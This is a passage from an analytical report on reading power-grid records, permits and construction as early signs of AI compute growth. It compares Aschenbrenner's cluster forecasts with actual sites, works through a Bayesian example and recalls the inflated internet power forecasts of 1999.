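| Air permit | A few months to 3 years | As little as $900, plus engineering | Anyone |
| Visible construction | 1–3.6 years from land clearing, about 5 months from a finished roof | Up to about $5 billion | Anyone with satellite images |
| Energized load | None | About $15 billion, including chips | Utility; outsiders can sometimes detect the heat |

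The minimum bills assume a charge of $10 per kilowatt per month. They use minimums of 60% and 80% of contracted demand, which two Virginia utilities had proposed, according to Utility Dive.

Later signals usually reflect more spending. A developer can request 500 MW several years ahead for $100,000 and drop the request for almost nothing more. By the time the buildings have roofs, the owner may have spent billions of dollars, but the computers may be only five months from starting. Air permits are an exception because they come fairly late and can still be very cheap. Power purchase agreements (PPAs) are early and expensive, but many aren't tied to a particular campus. The electric service agreement is probably the best compromise, since it can give several years' notice and is expensive to abandon.

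Developers hide much of their early work behind vaguely named companies and nondisclosure agreements. Construction is harder to hide. Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, according to Epoch AI, though clouds can block the view.

Companies arrange power before chips because power usually takes longer to get. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, while building a very large data center or power plant takes two to three years. A new advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build, so it could be an even earlier sign of growth in AI computing.

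Epoch AI also estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year between planning and use. If so, power records should give more notice as campuses grow. But companies can build faster than expected. The same article gave a date of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion campus, but Epoch AI now expects it to be complete in 2028.

### Aschenbrenner's 10 GW cluster

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that predicted very fast AI progress. One essay, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, was an early attempt to support that prediction with power deals. Aschenbrenner assumed that training compute would keep growing about 3.2-fold a year and calculated how large a chip cluster this would require. As evidence that companies were already building on this scale, he cited Amazon's purchase of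 a 1 GW campus beside a nuclear plant and rumors of a 1 GW cluster in Kuwait. He concluded that power had become a tighter limit than money.

The table compares his forecasts with the largest single sites.

| Year | Forecast computing (H100-equivalents) | Forecast power | Largest single site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | 0.1 GW | Colossus 1: 100,000, about 0.14 GW |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | Colossus 2: 1.5 million, about 1.7 GW |
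| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | Hyperion: 3.7 million; Fairwater Wisconsin: about 2.7 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | Too early to score |

The 2026 forecast was very accurate, if anything slightly low. The deals he cited were weaker evidence. The Amazon campus he cited was at Susquehanna, but Amazon first reached 1 GW at New Carlisle, using grid power. Epoch AI's June 2026 list includes no site in Kuwait.

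The 2028 forecast of 10 GW looks much too high for a single site. Fairwater Wisconsin's 2.3 GW of IT power comes to about 2.7 GW with cooling, or 27% of the forecast. If the record for a single site then doubled every ten months, it would reach 10 GW around the start of 2030.

Part of the gap comes from more efficient chips. Aschenbrenner allowed 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent for every year because he expected only limited efficiency gains. Epoch AI's projection for the Stargate campus in Milam County, Texas, implies about half a kilowatt per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 10 million H100-equivalents in his forecast would need only 4.8 GW. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* also calculated that a data center of the size expected around 2028 could train a model about ten times as large as he had estimated.

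A larger site could still appear by the end of 2028, since some campuses take little more than a year to build. The most obvious candidate is the 10 GW campus that OpenAI leased in August 2026. But it would have to be finished within 28 months, about as long as the 1.2 GW Abilene campus took.

Linking several sites would help. OpenAI's four Stargate sites in Texas and New Mexico are a more realistic group than the five largest planned sites in Epoch AI's ranking, which total 9.1 GW of IT power but belong to five different companies. The Stargate sites should have 6.6 GW of facility power by the end of 2028 if they open on time. If the three newer sites match the efficiency projected for Milam County, the group would have about 12 million H100-equivalents, more than Aschenbrenner forecast.

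So linking sites could still make the computing forecast come true, but not the power forecast. OpenAI would also have to use nearly all of the four campuses for one training run, a much larger share of its capacity than the 17% estimated earlier for a 100-day run in 2025. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in a footnote that spreading training across many locations would make the power much easier to find.

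A 100 GW cluster is unlikely by 2030, even if it is spread across linked sites. It would use 876 TWh a year, by Aschenbrenner's calculation. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects that all US data centers combined will use 649 TWh in 2030, or up to 843 TWh in its highest case. That estimate starts from chip shipments rather than connection requests. An earlier Epoch AI study, as summarized by Human Progress, projected that the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 would need 9 GW if past trends continued.

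### How much should a doubling change our minds?

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In terms of odds, it is:

*odds after = odds before × (chance of the signal if planned training rose ÷ chance of the signal if it did not)*

As an example with invented numbers, suppose we think there is a 40% chance that AI companies have sharply increased their planned training over the past year. We then learn that the queue of requests to connect to the grid has doubled. An increase in planned training would probably double the queue, but a rush by developers to claim sites they hope to sell could double it just as easily.

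| Signal | Chance if planned training rose | Chance if it did not | New belief if we see the signal | New belief if we don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load queue doubles | 80% | 70% | 43% | 31% |
| Contracted load under construction doubles | 60% | 15% | 73% | 24% |

The doubled queue raises our belief only from 40% to 43%. A doubling of contracted load under construction raises it to 73%, because few companies would spend billions of dollars on buildings they don't expect to use.

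The second result depends heavily on the 15%. AI companies also build campuses to serve users, and that demand could grow quickly while training plans stay the same. If that growth increased the 15% to 40%, our belief would rise only to 50%. We also shouldn't treat the two signals as independent, because many of the campuses under construction were once in the queue.

### What else moves the records

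Filing deadlines can concentrate months of requests or paperwork into a few weeks. ERCOT gave developers 22 days to submit their studies after the Batch Zero rules became final, and the Texas queue had jumped before those rules took effect. New fees can reduce requests by leading developers to drop their backup sites.

Lower interest rates reduce the cost of holding a place in the queue. In the earlier example of a refundable $25 million deposit, each developer filed six requests when the interest rate was 8%. At 4%, each would file eight, so the queue would grow by a third even though nobody had planned another campus.

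Some of the growth in requests comes from other industries. Cryptocurrency mines made up 8.8%, or about 20 GW, of the 226 GW Texas queue in December 2025 (Wang, 2025, *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth*). Hydrogen plants and factories accounted for nearly 40 GW more. The queue had reached 38 GW in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ERCOT (2026) describes an initial wave of requests, a quieter period and then a rush of requests for firm service from AI data centers.

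Clean-energy targets mainly affect PPAs. Suppose a company uses 30 million MWh a year and raises the share it matches with clean power from 70% to 100%. It would have to contract for another 9 million MWh a year, or about 3.4 GW of wind and solar farms running at 30% of capacity, even if it bought no new chips.

Longer waits for a connection are the easiest cause to overlook. If applicants and their plans stay the same:

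*size of the queue = gigawatts requested each year × years spent waiting*

EPRI once put the usual wait for a data center connection at one to two years, but the wait can now be as long as seven. If companies request 10 GW a year, the queue holds 20 GW when the wait is two years and 70 GW when it is seven. Longer waits could therefore make a queue 3.5 times as large even if demand stayed the same. They can't explain all of the increase in Texas, where the queue grew 8.5-fold in less than two years.

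Load forecasts can also change much faster than companies' plans. Ross (2026) reported in *Galloping Growth or Dot-Com Deja Vu?* that the US Energy Information Administration cut its forecast of Texas demand growth in 2026 from 15.7% to 9.6% in one month.

### The internet forecasts of 1999

Utilities have been through a similar rush before. In May 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet used 8% of US electricity and that all computing used 13%. They thought it reasonable to expect that half the grid would power the digital economy within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article and the dispute that followed. Mills was a science advisor to a group with ties to the coal industry, which stood to gain from high forecasts.

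Huber and Mills made a large error in assuming that a typical personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts. At 12 hours a week, that comes to 624 kilowatt-hours a year, which they rounded up to 1,000. Their critics put a PC and monitor at about 150 watts, or 94 kilowatt-hours a year for the same use. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, reported that correcting this and other assumptions cut the estimate for the internet by a factor of eight. All office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3% of US electricity, not 13%. National electricity sales were also growing more slowly than before the internet boom, at 2.1% a year instead of 2.6%.

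The New York Times reported in April 2001 that 46 server farms had asked Con Edison, New York City's utility, for at least 500 MW, in a passage that Reed (2001) quoted skeptically on a mailing list. All US data centers that hosted computers for other companies together used less than 500 MW in 2000, according to Berkeley Lab's *Data center energy use* (2002).

Most of the new load never came. Austin's utility prepared for 100 MW of data centers in early 2001 and got 6 MW, according to *Data Center Power 'Catastrophe' Never Materialized* (Buildings, 2002). Developers canceled many projects, and the data centers that opened were often half empty. Even full ones used much less power than expected. Berkeley Lab examined the power bills of five data centers and found that the computers drew a quarter to a third of what the buildings could support. In *Data center power requirements* (2003), Mitchell-Jackson,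 Koomey and colleagues blamed the high estimates partly on oversized backup systems and safety margins. Utilities responded with infrastructure charges that shifted some of the risk to developers, as today's large-load tariffs do.

Power companies lost billions of dollars in the early 2000s, and several independent producers went bankrupt. The internet forecasts were only part of the cause, since deregulation had also encouraged investors to build too many gas plants.

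The internet kept growing. According to Shehabi (2025), data centers' electricity use doubled between 2000 and 2005, then stayed nearly flat from 2008 to 2014 as companies moved to more efficient buildings and used their servers more fully. NASEO (2026) notes that data centers used about 2% of US electricity by 2010, though this figure excludes the PCs that Huber and Mills had counted. Berkeley Lab found that data centers' use then rose from 58 TWh in 2014 to 176 TWh in 2023. Smith and colleagues put the 2024 figure at 192 TWh, or 4.7% of US electricity.

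The precedent is a good reason to distrust a large queue, but recent requests have been more accurate. Austin got 6% of the load it expected, while Texas data centers due in 2022–2024 reached about half of what they had requested. Electricity use can also be a poor measure of progress. Someone who judged the internet by its power use from 2008 to 2014, when that use was flat, would have missed most of its growth.

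### When the grid is full

Contracts can also understate demand. Suppose a region can connect 4 GW of data centers a year, and AI companies want 3 GW in the first year, 6 GW in the second and 12 GW in the third. If the utility signs contracts only for what it can connect, it will sign 3, 4 and 4 GW. Contracts stop growing in the third year even though demand doubles. With a limit like this, flat contracts in the Bayes example would be about equally likely whether or not planned training had risen, so they should hardly change our belief about whether it had.

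Companies that can't get a new grid connection can build their own gas plants, move to another region or take over an existing customer's connection. Aschenbrenner wondered when technology companies would start buying aluminum smelters for their power contracts, since a large smelter can use more than 900 MW. Bitcoin miners are already converting sites to AI. These moves don't necessarily add a new contract to the local utility's total, so higher prices for sites that already have power may be a better sign of demand.

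Some European cities may already be near this point. Archdesk's *Global AI Data Center Construction 2026* (2026), a software vendor's review, cites the real estate firm JLL for waits of about eight years for a new 50 MW site in London and ten in Amsterdam. National limits differ too. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 GW of AI data centers would need about 2.5% of China's generating capacity, 5% of the US's, 25% of Japan's, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's.

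### China and other blind spots

China is the largest gap in these records because it has no public load queue like the one in Texas. Even a published queue might reveal little, because a Chinese company with plenty of power nearby could wait to apply until it had secured chips. Companies in the United States apply years ahead because power is scarce. Chinese chips also tend to do less computing per watt than Nvidia's latest, so the same megawatts would support less training.

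Satellite images can fill part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which is roughly 80,000–100,000 H100-equivalents. But Epoch AI's June list of large data centers included only one site in China, Alibaba's in Zhangbei. The earlier study that Human Progress summarized found that China had about 15% of the computing power in its global dataset and the United States had 75%. A list of only a few Chinese sites could easily leave out a large part of China's share.

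US utility data don't cover the data centers that American companies build abroad. Epoch AI expects one of these, OpenAI's Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates, to have about 2 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, twice as many as Abilene.
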